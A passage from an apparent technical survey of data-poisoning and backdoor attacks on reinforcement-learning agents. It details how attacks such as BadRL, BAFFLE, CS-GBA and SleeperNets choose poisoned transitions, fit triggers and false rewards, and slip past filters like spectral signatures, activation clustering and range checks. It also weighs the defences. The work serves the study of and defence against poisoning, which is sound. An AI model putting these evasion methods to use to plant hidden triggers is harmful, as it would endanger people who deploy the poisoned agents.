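V(s) = Q*(s, π*(s)) − Q*(s, a†)

Q* stands for the Q-values of the best policy, and π*(s) for its action in state s. If moving right has a Q-value of 12 and standing still has one of 11.9, the attack value is 0.1, but if standing still has a Q-value of only 4, the attack value is 8. The attacker doesn't know the agent's learning algorithm but estimates the Q-values in a simulator of the game. As the agent trains, the attacker compares the attack value of each suitable state with those seen so far, poisons only the states with the highest values, and stops when the budget runs out.

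At a poisoned step, the attacker adds the trigger to the game image, can override the agent's action, and replaces the reward. The target action earns the smallest positive reward in the game, which would pass a range check. Other actions earn the negative of that amount, which would stand out in any game that never deducts points.

The attacker also fits the trigger to the targeted images, adjusting it until training on images with the trigger moves the network's weights in a direction related to that from training on images without it. This makes ordinary training less likely to erase the backdoor. The table gives the results for four Atari games.

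| Game | Share of training steps poisoned | Target action taken when trigger present | Return lost with trigger | Return kept without trigger | Share of test states given the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.003% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4.7% |
| Breakout | 0.003% | 100% | 85% | 100% | 0.5% |
| Qbert | 0.002% | 100% | 76% | 94% | 1.0% |
| Space Invaders | 0.002% | 100% | 76% | 99% | 4.9% |

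An earlier attack, TrojDRL, poisoned 0.025% of the training steps. Much of the improvement on that rate comes from fitting the trigger. When Cui and colleagues used a hand-made trigger in Breakout at 0.003%, the agent took the target action in only 4% of the triggered states. Raising the rate to 0.3% damaged the agents enough that anyone testing them would notice. Even with no trigger present, the agent trained with the hand-made trigger kept only 0.2% of its normal return, and the one trained with the fitted trigger kept 24%.

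How many steps 0.003% represents is unclear. It would be 300 steps in a training run of 10 million. But Cui and colleagues also report that the Breakout agent had fully learned the backdoor after 30,000 training steps, and 0.003% of 30,000 is less than one, so the two figures presumably count steps differently.

A backdoor can work with so few altered transitions because genuine observations don't contain the trigger. The attacker therefore supplies 100% of the data about what to do when it appears, compared with 40% of the relevant data for Risky. Cui and colleagues' proof that a suitable backdoor exists assumes that an image with the trigger never occurs naturally. This assumption also weakens the case for stealth because, if it holds, a good enough model of natural images could detect each poisoned image individually, however few there were.

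Cui and colleagues tested two defences, neither of which screens training data. Neural Cleanse examines the finished network and tries to reconstruct a trigger from it. In Breakout, it pointed to two places in the image, both wrong. RL sanitization uses clean observations to learn how the game's images normally vary, then strips everything else from new images before the agent acts on them. Even with the recommended 32,768 clean samples, the trigger still worked every time. These results show that the backdoor is hard to find or disable after training, but they provide no evidence about residual checks, spectral signatures or activation clustering.

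Later work has continued to optimise the trigger. *TooBadRL* (2025) chooses when to insert it, which part of the observation to change and what value to use, and reports success rates of 97% to 99.9% on four control tasks with PPO, a widely used training algorithm. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) points out that, on a real robot, the attacker may control only the camera image and not the other sensor readings the agent receives.

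### Erasing rare sequences

An attacker can also do harm by removing experience that the agent needs. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Man and colleagues, 2025) describes such an attack, called CSDPC. The attacker supplies or processes part of an offline dataset and makes small changes to the recorded states and actions. The attack needs no trigger, so the agent performs badly whenever it runs.

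The attack has four steps, which the warehouse robot can illustrate:

1. The attacker groups similar state-action pairs into a small number of units, such as "driving straight", "braking" and "turning left". Zhou and colleagues use k-means for this.
2. The attacker cuts the trajectories into short sequences and writes each as a list of units, merging repeats. "Straight, straight, brake, left, left" becomes "straight, brake, left". Zhou and colleagues call this a decision pattern.
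3. The attacker counts how often each pattern occurs and selects the rarest. The robot may have driven down a clear aisle thousands of times but backed out of a blocked one only a few times.
4. For each selected sequence, the attacker generates several slightly altered versions and keeps the one whose pattern is most common in the dataset.

After the last step, a record of backing out of an aisle falls into the same group as ordinary driving. The agent has fewer examples of the rare manoeuvre, and the altered ones may teach it the wrong response.

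In most of the experiments, Zhou and colleagues allow each number in a state to change by up to 5% of the largest number in that state, rather than 5% of its own value. They limit changes to actions in the same way. If a state contains a speed of 4.0 and a joint angle of 0.1, each may change by almost 0.2, so the angle could nearly triple. A residual check might detect such a change if the reference model predicted joint angles accurately.

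### Why long sequences are poorly covered

Zhou and colleagues explain the attack through coverage, which describes how well the dataset represents what a policy would do. The usual measure is the concentrability coefficient:

C = max over (s, a) of d(s, a) / μ(s, a)

Here d(s, a) is the share of its time that the target policy spends on a pair, with later steps counting for less, and μ(s, a) is the pair's share of the dataset. If the policy spends 10% of its time on a pair that makes up 1% of the data, the ratio is 10. The maximum covers only pairs that appear in the dataset, since the ratio would otherwise be infinite. For a single step, Zhou and colleagues give this bound on the error in the Q-values:

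error ≤ 2 R C δ / (1 − γ)

R is the largest possible reward, γ is the discount factor, and δ is the agent's error in fitting the data it has. The same fitting error can do more harm where data coverage is poor.

They then replace single pairs with sequences τ of l steps. The probability of a sequence is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The environment is the same for the target policy and for the policy that collected the data, so its probabilities cancel in the ratio:

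d(τ) / μ(τ) = product over the l steps of π(a | s) / μ(a | s) ≤ Cˡ

Suppose a manoeuvre takes five correct actions in a row. The target policy always takes them, but the policy that collected the data took each one only half the time. The full manoeuvre is therefore 2⁵ = 32 times rarer in the data than under the target policy, and a ten-step manoeuvre would be 1,024 times rarer. A dataset can cover each step fairly well and still contain very few complete examples of a long manoeuvre.

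The bound is weaker support for the attack than this example suggests, because it is only an upper limit on the error and the actual error may be far smaller. The derivation also assumes that no ratio of action probabilities exceeds C, which doesn't follow from the definition of C. Suppose the target policy spends 1% of its time in state X and 99% in state Y, while the dataset is split evenly between them. In X, the policy always takes an action that the dataset contains only 10% of the time, and in Y, the policy's action probabilities match the dataset's. Then C is 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98, but the action ratio in X is 1 / 0.1 = 10. The bound holds if C is instead defined as the largest ratio of action probabilities.

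The coefficient is also hard to use to explain erasure because it excludes sequences that never occur in the dataset. Making a rare sequence rarer raises the coefficient, but erasing its last example removes the sequence from the calculation, so the coefficient can fall even though coverage has become worse.

### What the altered sequences did to the agents

The case for CSDPC therefore depends mainly on its experiments. Zhou and colleagues used datasets of a million transitions for each of three simulated robots and 100,000 for a simulated car. They altered 1% of each dataset, which is 10,000 transitions per robot and 1,000 for the car, and trained agents with four offline algorithms. On average, the agents' return fell by 83%. It fell by 90% when the attacker first trained an agent on the clean data and grouped the state-action pairs by that agent's internal features. The attacks harmed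 the car least, reducing return by 68% without this extra step and 85% with it.

Altering 5% of the dataset instead of only the rarest 1% of sequences raised the average losses only slightly, to 89% and 93%. Zhou and colleagues also found that rare sequences were better targets than those with high Q-values. They suggest that high-value sequences tend to be common, so the agent has plenty of other examples to learn from. This doesn't conflict with BadRL, whose attacker looks for states where one action is much better than another and leaves the agent's normal behaviour unchanged.

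Two results suggest that poor coverage is only part of the explanation. Behavioural cloning, one of the four algorithms, imitates the recorded actions and learns no Q-values, so the bound on Q-value error doesn't apply to it. It still lost between 67% and 89% of its return without the learned features. Zhou and colleagues also did less damage by deleting the rare sequences than by altering them, so the false examples must do harm beyond the loss of the genuine ones.

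This comparison also matters for filtering, because even a perfect filter could only delete the altered sequences. It could not recover the originals, so the agent would still have gaps in its data.

The size of the losses needs independent confirmation. Zhou and colleagues averaged each agent's return over 50 test runs but list only one random seed for the robot tasks and one for driving. Training the same algorithm on the same data with another seed can produce a noticeably different agent, and their results don't show how much of the variation in returns comes from the choice of seed.

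They also report that an attacker with access to only 1% of the data achieves 86% of the effect of one with full access. That figure matches only their largest changes, of up to 25%, which cut one robot's return by 77% under limited access and 90% under full access, a ratio of about 86%. The 5% changes used for the main results cut it by 70% under limited access and 86% under full access, a ratio of about 81%.

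Zhou and colleagues also don't report how many transitions this attacker altered. They list poisoning rates of both 1% and 5% for an attacker with access to 1% of the data. Such an attacker can't alter 5% of the whole dataset, so the rate is presumably a share of the accessible part. If so, the smaller attack changed only 100 of the million transitions and still cut the robot's return from 3,132 to 952, a far more striking result than the headline figure.

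### The one detector that Zhou and colleagues ran

Zhou and colleagues poisoned 5% of the data to test CSDPC against GradCon, an anomaly detector from computer vision that scores an item by the gradients it produces in a trained network. They measured precision (the share of flagged items that are poisoned) and recall (the true-positive rate). The F1 score combines the two and is high only if both are.

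| Average over three robot tasks | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data | 7.8% | 24.8% | 12.5% |
| Clean data | 7.6% | 24.7% | 12.0% |

GradCon missed three quarters of the poisoned items and gave poisoned and clean data almost the same scores, although Zhou and colleagues cite F1 scores above 87% for it on other datasets. The result is good evidence that GradCon, as they used it, could not detect the changes.

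But GradCon is a weak test of an attack that alters how often sequences occur. A defender with a trusted dataset could count decision patterns in the trusted and suspect data and look for ones that have become rarer. Zhou and colleagues did not try this or run a residual check, CUSUM or TRIM. They proposed checking whether sequences are consistent, generating extra data for poorly covered regions, and making agents more cautious about rare sequences, but did not test any of these defenses.

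### Transitions with large errors

An attacker can also find influential transitions by looking at how far each one would move the agent's estimates. *CS-GBA* (Zhao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses the temporal-difference error, the gap between a Q-value and its target in the Q-learning update.

The attacker trains a Q-network on the clean dataset, calculates the temporal-difference error for every transition, and poisons the 5% with the largest errors. If the network predicts a return of 9 for a robot's action but the recorded transition implies a return of 2, the error is 7, and the update is seven times as large as for an error of 1.

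Like BadRL, CS-GBA plants a backdoor that needs a trigger to activate it when the agent runs. The trigger sets one number in the state to a high but valid value, its 95th percentile in the dataset, and leaves related numbers unchanged. For example, the warehouse robot's recorded speed might be high while its wheel sensors show slow rotation. The attacker pairs the altered state with a harmful action close to a recorded one and assigns the pair a high reward.

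Zhao and colleagues attacked CQL, IQL and BCQ, three offline algorithms designed to avoid actions that the dataset doesn't support. Keeping the harmful action close to recorded ones helps the attack work despite this design. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, a trigger at every tenth step cut the return from 3,430 to 452 for CQL, from 1,429 to 141 for IQL and from 2,035 to 372 for BCQ. BAFFLE, an earlier attack that poisons 10% of the dataset, left higher returns in all three cases.

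To test the selection method, Zhao and colleagues poisoned a random 5% of the transitions instead. The table shows the CQL agents' returns. A lower return under the trigger means a stronger attack.

| Task | No trigger, largest errors | Trigger every 10 steps, random | Trigger every 10 steps, largest errors | Trigger every 20 steps, random | Trigger every 20 steps, largest errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
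| Walker2d | 3,430 | 2,972 | 452 | 3,290 | 3,166 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,726 | 3,310 | 2,873 | 4,019 | 3,669 |
| Hopper | 1,941 | 1,031 | 33 | 1,711 | 1,377 |

Selection made a large difference in Walker2d and Hopper when the trigger appeared every ten steps. When it appeared every 20 steps, the Walker2d agent kept most of its return with either method. The highest-ranked transitions are also not always the most effective to poison. Poisoning those ranked between 5% and 10% was usually less effective than poisoning the top 5%, but in Hopper, with a trigger every 20 steps, it lowered the return to 810, compared with 1,377 for the top 5%.

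Zhao and colleagues tried a larger budget but not a smaller one, so their results don't show how few altered transitions would be enough. Poisoning the top 10% strengthened the attack on Walker2d but lowered the return without a trigger from 3,430 to 2,382. In Hopper, that return fell from 1,941 to 937. These drops show that the attacker can add only so much poison before the agent visibly deteriorates.

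The paper describes the trigger as able to bypass anomaly filters, but the only defence in its experiments was the caution built into the three algorithms, which don't screen the dataset. A range check would miss the trigger because each value is valid by itself. A filter that checked related values together might catch it, since the trigger breaks a strong correlation between them.

### What the percentages measure

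The poisoning rates of these attacks run from 0.002% to 5%, but they have different denominators and the attacks have different aims.

| Attack | Needs a trigger? | Poisoning rate | Share of what? | Filter run on the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four forged Risky rewards | No | 0.4% | Transitions in a dataset of 1,000 | Worked example only |
| BadRL | Yes | 0.002% to 0.003% | Steps during online training | None |
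| CSDPC | No | 1% in the main results | Transitions in an offline dataset | GradCon, at 5% |
| CS-GBA | Yes | 5% | Transitions in an offline dataset | None |

The denominator of BadRL's poisoning rate grows as the agent trains. If the agent has learned the backdoor and then trains for twice as long without forgetting it, the rate halves even though the attacker has altered no further transitions. The rates for CSDPC and CS-GBA are fractions of fixed datasets. In a dataset of a million transitions, they correspond to 10,000 altered transitions for CSDPC and 50,000 for CS-GBA.

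In attacks that use a trigger, the attacker also has to intervene after training to show the agent the trigger. BadRL showed it in 0.5% to 4.9% of test states, a far larger share than it altered during training. CSDPC has to change the agent's ordinary behaviour, for which the dataset contains genuine examples, but the attacker needs no further access once training has started.

A very low poisoning rate makes even a good filter's alarms harder to act on. Suppose a filter catches every poisoned step and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. If 0.003% of the steps are poisoned, it flags about 333 clean steps for every poisoned one. Deleting every flagged step would remove only about 1% of the data, but it could still hurt the agent, because the clean steps that look implausible are often the rare ones, and the CSDPC experiments suggest that an agent can depend heavily on rare experience.

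## What happens when poisoned transitions are mixed into a large valid dataset?

Even when as much as 1% of a large dataset is poisoned, most of a fairly accurate detector's alarms can be false. The filters researchers have tried on mixed attacks were usually far from accurate, although one found every poisoned transition when applied to a particular agent's network.

### How many flags are correct

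Suppose an offline dataset has a million transitions and 1% of them are poisoned. A detector catches 90% of the poisoned transitions and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones:

| | Poisoned | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,000 | 49,500 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 940,500 |

Only about 15% of the 58,500 flags are correct, and 1,000 poisoned transitions stay in the dataset. In general, the share of flags that are correct is

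precision = pt / ( pt + (1 − p) f )

where p is the poisoned share of the dataset, t is the true-positive rate and f is the false-positive rate. When poison is rare, precision falls almost in proportion to p. At 0.003%, the dataset has 30 poisoned transitions, and the same detector catches 27 of them along with about 50,000 clean ones. About one flag in 1,850 is then correct. For half the flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag no more than 0.0027% of the clean transitions.

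The defender could delete every flagged transition without inspecting any. In the 1% example, this removes 5% of the clean data and cuts the poisoned share from 1% to about 0.11%. That would probably stop an attack that needs most of its transitions to survive, but it might not stop one that needs as few as BadRL did. The 1,000 poisoned transitions that remain are likely to be those most like genuine data, so a second pass with the same detector may find few of them.

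Counting the flags can still reveal that something is wrong. On a clean dataset, this detector would flag about 50,000 transitions, with a standard deviation of about 218 if its errors are independent. The 58,500 flags are 39 standard deviations above that. But this comparison works only if the defender knows the false-positive rate precisely. A clean dataset from a slightly different warehouse, where the detector wrongly flags 5.85% of transitions, would give the same count. At a poisoning rate of 0.003%, the poison adds only about 26 flags, too few to notice.

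### Teaching an agent to fail

*BAFFLE* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2022) adds poisoned data to offline datasets of the kind that researchers share online. The attacker plants a backdoor that makes the agent fail when a trigger appears. This requires examples of harmful actions, which are scarce in a dataset recorded by a competent policy. Giving good actions a low reward whenever the trigger is present would discourage those actions but wouldn't teach the agent a harmful alternative.

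The attacker therefore runs an ordinary offline algorithm on the clean dataset with its goal reversed, so that the agent learns to get the lowest possible return. In Half-Cheetah, this failing agent scored −374, while the best normal agent scored 4,706. The attacker then picks 10% of the transitions at random and makes three changes to each:

- The state now contains the trigger.
- The action is the one that the failing agent would take in that state.
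- The reward is the 75th percentile of the clean rewards.

An agent that trains on the mixture learns to expect high rewards for harmful actions when the trigger is present. In the three robot tasks, the trigger sets three velocity readings to their median values in the dataset. In Carla-Lane, a simulated driving task, the trigger is a white square that covers less than 1% of the camera image.

The false reward would pass a range check, since a quarter of the genuine rewards are at least as high, and the median velocities would pass too. However, if the attacker writes the same values every time, as the method describes, 100,000 transitions in a dataset of a million share exactly the same reward and three velocities. Genuine velocities rarely repeat to the last decimal place, so counting repeated values could expose the attack. The attacker could avoid this by varying the values slightly.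 Gong and colleagues found that adding sensor noise to the trigger barely changed its effect on trained agents, which suggests that small variations in the training data would do little to weaken the attack.

The table averages results over the nine offline algorithms used to train agents on each of the four tasks. Losses are on a scale where the failing agent scores 0 and the best clean agent scores 1.

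| Task | Return lost without trigger | Return lost with trigger for 20 steps in a row | Return lost with trigger at about 20 separate steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 9.6% | 63.2% | 28.3% |
| Half-Cheetah | 0.3% | 53.9% | 12.9% |
| Walker2D | 3.0% | 64.7% | 14.9% |
| Carla-Lane | 0.7% | 47.4% | 20.1% |

In the robot tasks, the attacker shows the trigger for only 20 of the 1,000 steps in a full run, or 2%. Showing it in one block does more damage than spreading it out, probably because a robot can recover from a single bad action more easily than from 20 in a row. The trigger has little effect on agents without the backdoor. When it appeared at every 20th step, clean agents lost 3.3% of their return on average, while poisoned agents lost 27.4%.

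The Carla-Lane average is not very informative about the agents someone might use. The best clean agent scored 440, but five of the nine poisoned agents scored below 50 even without the trigger. One of these five scored −16 without the trigger and −135 with it, which counts as a 94% loss. Three poisoned agents drove well without the trigger. When it appeared for 20 steps, two of their scores fell from about 400 to just over 200, while the third fell only from 420 to 379.

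Gong and colleagues also tried to remove the backdoor by training the poisoned agents further on clean transitions, for a tenth of the original training time. Returns with the trigger present then rose by 3.4% in Hopper, 8.1% in Half-Cheetah and 1.2% in Carla-Lane, and fell by 0.9% in Walker2D. As with BadRL, clean data contains almost nothing that contradicts the backdoor.

The lowest poisoning rate tested was 10% of the dataset, so the results don't show whether the backdoor would survive a filter that removed most but not all of the poisoned transitions.

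### What the filters found

Gong and colleagues ran activation clustering and spectral signatures on the networks of the poisoned agents. For activation clustering, they treated a cluster as poisoned if it held less than 35% of the activations. They set spectral signatures to remove 1.2 times as many items as were actually poisoned. These are the averages for the robot tasks:

| Task | Filter | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
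|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Activation clustering | 10.4% | 17.3% | 14% |
| Hopper | Spectral signatures | 9.3% | 10.6% | 10% |
| Half-Cheetah | Activation clustering | 5.1% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Half-Cheetah | Spectral signatures | 6.9% | 7.1% | 8% |
| Walker2D | Activation clustering | 18.7% | 35.9% | 21% |
| Walker2D | Spectral signatures | 19.0% | 30.5% | 22% |

With 10% of the data poisoned, flagging transitions at random would give a precision of 10%. In Hopper and Half-Cheetah, the filters' precision was about 10% or lower.

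The averages don't show how much activation clustering's results differed between agents. The differences were especially large in Carla-Lane, where its precision averaged 39.4% and its recall averaged 49.5%. It found every poisoned item in the CQL agent's network with no false alarms and every one in the IQL agent's network with a precision of 89%, but it found none in the networks of three other agents. Results also varied in Walker2D, where it caught 70% of the poisoned items in the CQL agent's network with a precision of 99%.

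Activation clustering found every poisoned item when it used the networks of the three Carla-Lane agents that drove well, although for one of them only about half the flags were correct. It failed to detect the poison when it used the networks of most agents that drove badly. Perhaps a network that has learned little about driving also fails to represent the trigger clearly. If so, the filter works best on the agents people are most likely to deploy, and its average performance across all agents understates its value.

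A defender could also train several agents with different algorithms on the same suspect dataset and run the filter on each. It would be hard to know which results to trust, because some agents' networks produced mostly false alarms. Gong and colleagues did not test this approach, and it would have helped much less in Hopper and Half-Cheetah, where neither filter exceeded an F1 score of 33% for any agent.

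Neural Cleanse, which also missed BadRL's trigger in Breakout, identified only two of the 36 poisoned agents. It looks for a pattern that always leads to the same output, but the harmful action in BAFFLE varies with the state. Gong and colleagues later also tested a defence that Bharti and colleagues designed for reinforcement learning. With the trigger present, it raised the behavioural cloning agent's return in Hopper from 911 to 1,502, but the BCQ agent's only from 1,854 to 1,864.

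### Triggers made of ordinary traffic

BAFFLE's white square is visible to anyone who looks at the image. *Stop-and-Go* (Wang, Sarkar and colleagues, 2020) described an earlier attack with triggers that could occur in normal traffic. The target is a self-driving car on a simulated circular road with human drivers. Small variations in the drivers' speeds build up into waves of stopping and starting, which the car learns to smooth out. The attacker drives the vehicle in front of the car.

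In one version of the attack, the backdoor is triggered when the self-driving car travels at about 4.0 metres per second, the attacker's car travels at about 2.0, and the gap between them is about 2.4 metres. A normal controller brakes here, but one with the backdoor accelerates and hits the attacker's car, and the attacker can then claim on the insurance. The attack caused a crash in all 20 simulations that Wang and colleagues ran with different starting conditions. Without the trigger, the backdoored controller earned an average total reward of 468, compared with 469 for the clean one.

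Wang and colleagues trained the backdoor by mixing 800 triggered samples into 80,000 genuine ones. To make sure the triggers weren't outliers, they measured their Mahalanobis distance from the genuine data:

d(x) = √( (x − x̄)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − x̄) )

Here x is a set of readings, x̄ is the average of the genuine ones, and Σ describes how much the readings vary and how they vary together. The distance is large if a reading is far from its average or if two readings depart from their usual relationship, so it might catch the CS-GBA trigger.

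About 99% of the genuine samples lay within a distance of 26.98, and the centre of the crash triggers lay at 8.8. A filter that discarded everything beyond 26.98 would remove about 800 genuine samples and keep a trigger at 8.8.

This check covers only the state. The harmful action, a mild acceleration, is also normal in itself but makes no sense in that state. At these speeds, the self-driving car would close the gap in a little over a second even without accelerating. A defender could probably find the triggered samples easily by comparing each recorded action with what a simple braking rule would do.

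Wang and colleagues tested two filters from image classification, spectral signatures and activation clustering. For spectral signatures, they separated the samples where the car accelerated from those where it slowed down, and found that the scores of the triggered samples fell within the range of the genuine ones. For activation clustering, they compared silhouette scores. A much higher score for the poisoned data would have suggested a separate cluster of poison, but the scores were 0.75 for the poisoned data and 0.74 for the genuine data. The genuine data evidently already splits well into two clusters, so finding two is not a sign of poison.

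The attacker in this scenario trains the controller and delivers it to a customer, who might never see the training data and so might be unable to run either filter on it. A plausible trigger is risky for the attacker, because ordinary traffic might set it off.

### Hiding in exploration

An agent that is still learning sometimes takes random actions to find out what they do. An attacker can also disguise tampering as this exploration. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Model and Method*, attack teams of cooperating agents by tampering with how the agents' actions are sampled during training. They limit the tampering so that the other agents cannot tell it from exploration noise, and report that it significantly undermines the team's learning.

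If a warehouse robot acts randomly in 10% of its steps, it will take about 100 random actions in 1,000 steps, with a standard deviation of about 9.5. Ten extra bad actions would look like normal variation. An attacker could also leave the number of random actions unchanged and bias which ones the robot takes.

The resulting transitions are all true records of what the robot did and how the environment responded. A residual check therefore has no false next state or reward to find, however accurate its reference model is. The attack does damage because the agents see too much of some actions and too little of others. To look for this kind of attack, a defender would have to test the choice of actions, perhaps by comparing their frequencies with those the exploration rule should produce.

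### Why image filters may transfer badly

Spectral signatures and activation clustering rely on class labels. Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, explain that a poisoned image has the trigger and the features of its true class but carries the label of another class, so it stands out among the genuine images with that label. A poisoned transition has no true class, so these filters can't detect it through the same mismatch.

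Image labels also concentrate the poison. In Tan and Shokri's main experiments, the attacker adds a trigger to 5% of the training images and gives them all the same label. With ten equally common classes, about a third of the images with that label are then poisoned. The guarantee for spectral signatures then requires the averages for the clean and poisoned images to be about 4σ apart. BAFFLE's harmful actions vary with the state, so grouping transitions by action may leave about 10% poison in every group, which would raise the required distance to almost 8σ.

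The clean data also changes as an agent learns. If the warehouse robot discovers a shortcut, its new trajectories will look unusual to a filter fitted on last week's data. The standard remedy for a poisoned classifier is to delete the suspicious examples and retrain from scratch. This is harder to apply to an agent that gathers its own experience, because the retrained agent would act differently and collect different data.

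An offline dataset may combine the experience of several policies. The Hopper dataset that Gong and colleagues used, for example, contains runs from both a mediocre and an expert policy. An algorithm that always returns two clusters may separate these policies instead of separating poisoned transitions from valid ones. Consecutive transitions are also closely related, but statistical tests often assume that examples are independent.

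Other detectors depend on properties of images. One method overlays an input with other images and checks whether the classifier's prediction stays suspiciously constant. Wang and colleagues point out that such mixing can fail with physical readings. Averaging the vehicle positions from two valid traffic scenes can produce a scene that could never occur.

### Attackers also beat filters in supervised learning

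These differences can't explain every failure, because attackers have also beaten filters on the static, labelled data they were designed for. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) presents three attacks that evade detectors based on nearest neighbours, training loss and singular-value decomposition. Adding 3% poisoned data raised a spam filter's error from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's error from 12% to 29%. Many earlier attacks, which were not designed to evade defences, failed against the same detectors.

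*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) traces the weakness of outlier filters to the assumption that poison lies far from clean data. Attackers can optimise their points to avoid detection, or place them close to one another. A detector that measures the distance to the nearest neighbour may miss such clusters, because each poisoned point has another beside it.

Tan and Shokri compared an ordinary backdoor attack with one designed to evade the filters. The adaptive attacker trains a second network to distinguish clean from poisoned images using the classifier's internal representations, and trains the classifier to make the two harder to tell apart. The table shows how often the trigger still worked after filtering in a classifier of small photographs.

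| Filter | Ordinary attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 1.5% | 97.3% |
| Activation clustering | 1.9% | 96.2% |

The filters almost eliminated the ordinary backdoor. The adaptive attack requires control of the training process, so someone who only supplies a dataset could not carry it out in this form. Gong and colleagues' attacker does not control training or tune the poison against either filter, yet both filters performed poorly on most of the agents. This is some evidence that the filters are weaker in reinforcement learning even when the attacker does not adapt to them.

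### Poison that looks like noise

Regression is a closer comparison for agents that learn Q-values, because it also fits a continuous number. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, let the attacker balance damage against the risk of detection by maximising

α × (error of the poisoned model) − (1 − α) × (risk of detection)

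where α is between 0 and 1. At α = 1, the attacker cares only about damage. The risk is lowest when the poisoned points all lie one standard deviation of the normal noise above the clean regression line, or all lie the same distance below it. Each point then looks like an ordinary measurement error, but the errors don't cancel out.

Suppose 20% of the points are poisoned, all one standard deviation above the line, and the noise in the genuine points follows a bell curve. The fitted line moves up by 0.2 standard deviations, so the poisoned points are now only 0.8 away from it. More than 40% of the genuine points are farther away than that. If the defender sets TRIM to drop 20% of the data, which is the correct share, it drops only genuine points in its first round. About twice as many of these come from below the line as from above it, so the next fit moves even higher.

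Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested three defences, TRIM, Huber regression and SEVER, on data about loans, heart disease, house prices and household energy use. Huber regression gives less weight to points with large errors, and SEVER removes points that pull the model unusually hard in one direction. The attacker did not know which defence was in use. At α = 0.1, where the attack puts stealth first, most defences made the model less accurate than it was with no defence. But an attack this cautious also does less damage, so the defences had less to repair.

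Several defences worked when poison was rare but failed when it was common. In an artificial example, TRIM began to miss poisoned points when they made up about 24% of the data, even though the defender had given it the exact number. By then, the poison had pulled the fitted line so far that genuine points had larger errors than poisoned ones.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose BayesClean, a defence that estimates the noise in the data along with the regression line and rejects points outside a band around the prediction. When the poison conflicts with the clean data, the estimated noise rises and the band widens. BayesClean requires neither a trusted dataset nor the number of poisoned points. It did better than most other defences when more than 20% to 30% of the data was poisoned, including against stealthy attacks. A wide band can also let poison through, so some of this advantage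 may come from deleting fewer genuine points.

BAFFLE, CSDPC and CS-GBA poison at most 10% of the dataset in their main experiments, which is below the range where BayesClean helps most. But the poisoned share can be much higher among the transitions that affect a single decision, as in the earlier example, where 40% of the Risky transitions were poisoned. A defence like BayesClean might therefore be more useful if it estimated the noise separately for each group of similar states and actions. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues did not test BayesClean on an agent's experience.

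## Does a check on the range of rewards stop an attack?

A range check is simpler than the filters Gong and colleagues tried on BAFFLE, yet it catches two well-known backdoor attacks, TrojDRL and SleeperNets, when they use rewards outside the range the task can give. Forcing those rewards back into range often makes the attacks fail. Neither measure stops an attacker who keeps every reward in range and also changes the recorded action.

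### Rewards that the task could never pay

In TrojDRL (Kiourti et al., 2019), the attacker adds a trigger to some of the agent's observations during training. The attacker then replaces the agent's reward with a fixed number c if the agent takes the target action, and with −c if it doesn't. The original attack set c to 1. In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) also tried larger values, up to 5 in the Atari games Breakout and Q*bert and up to 40 in Highway Merge, a driving simulation. Agents in the team's later experiments earned only about 15 in a whole run of Highway Merge.

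Large fixed rewards can also harm the agent's normal behaviour. If triggers appear at random and each one gives a reward of c, a slow route to the goal can give more total reward than a fast one because it passes more triggers. In a car-racing game, raising c from 5 to 10 increased the attack's success rate from 18% to 73% but left the agent with only 27% of its normal return. The success rate is the average probability that the agent takes the target action when the trigger is present.

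SleeperNets sets each false reward separately. The attacker waits until a run has ended and estimates V, the return that the agent earned from the next state onwards. In the strongest version, the reward at the triggered step becomes

1 − γV for the target action, and −γV for any other action.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and V is 10. The target action gets a reward of 1 − 9 = −8, and any other action gets −9. Adding the discounted future value of 9 gives totals of 1 and 0, so the target action has the higher total whatever happens later. The attacker also changes the reward of the previous step, so that the agent doesn't learn to avoid the states that lead to the trigger. One trigger can therefore produce one reward that is far too low and another that is far too high.

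This attack had a success rate of 100% in all six tasks, though the detailed results give 99.3% for Highway Merge, and the agents kept at least 96.5% of their normal return. In Breakout, the attacker stopped poisoning whenever the success rate reached 100%, which reduced the poisoning rate to 0.001% of training steps. But Rathbun and colleagues concede that the false rewards can grow without limit and that a scan for outliers may expose them.

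Genuine rewards in Q*bert lie between 0 and 1. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2025) found that TrojDRL and SleeperNets produced rewards as high as 6 and as low as −5 in that game. A range check flags these values and raises no false alarms, however rare the poison is, because the game can't produce rewards outside its range. A single reward of −5 is enough to show that something is wrong, though the check may miss some false rewards, such as a false 1.

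A range check requires the defender to know the true limits on rewards. If the defender instead takes the limits from the highest and lowest rewards in the suspect data, the attacker's own values will widen the range.

### Keeping rewards in range

Many training programs already clip rewards, which means replacing any value outside the range with the nearest limit. In Q*bert, a false reward of 5 becomes 1 and one of −5 becomes 0. Clipping weakens the attack but doesn't reveal it. If the program clips rewards before storing them, a later range check will find no values outside the range, so a defender who wants to use both should run the check before clipping.

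Rathbun and colleagues use a task with two actions to show why clipping can defeat an attack. One action, Stop, ends the run immediately and pays nothing. The other, Continue, pays nothing at first and then 1 at every later step, which gives a return of

γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ / (1 − γ)

The attacker wants the agent to choose Stop when the trigger is present. If rewards must stay between 0 and 1, the most the attacker can do at this step is set the reward to 1 for Stop and 0 for Continue. Stop is then worth 1, but Continue is still worth γ / (1 − γ) because of the rewards that follow. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, that is 9. Continue is worth more than Stop whenever γ is above one half.

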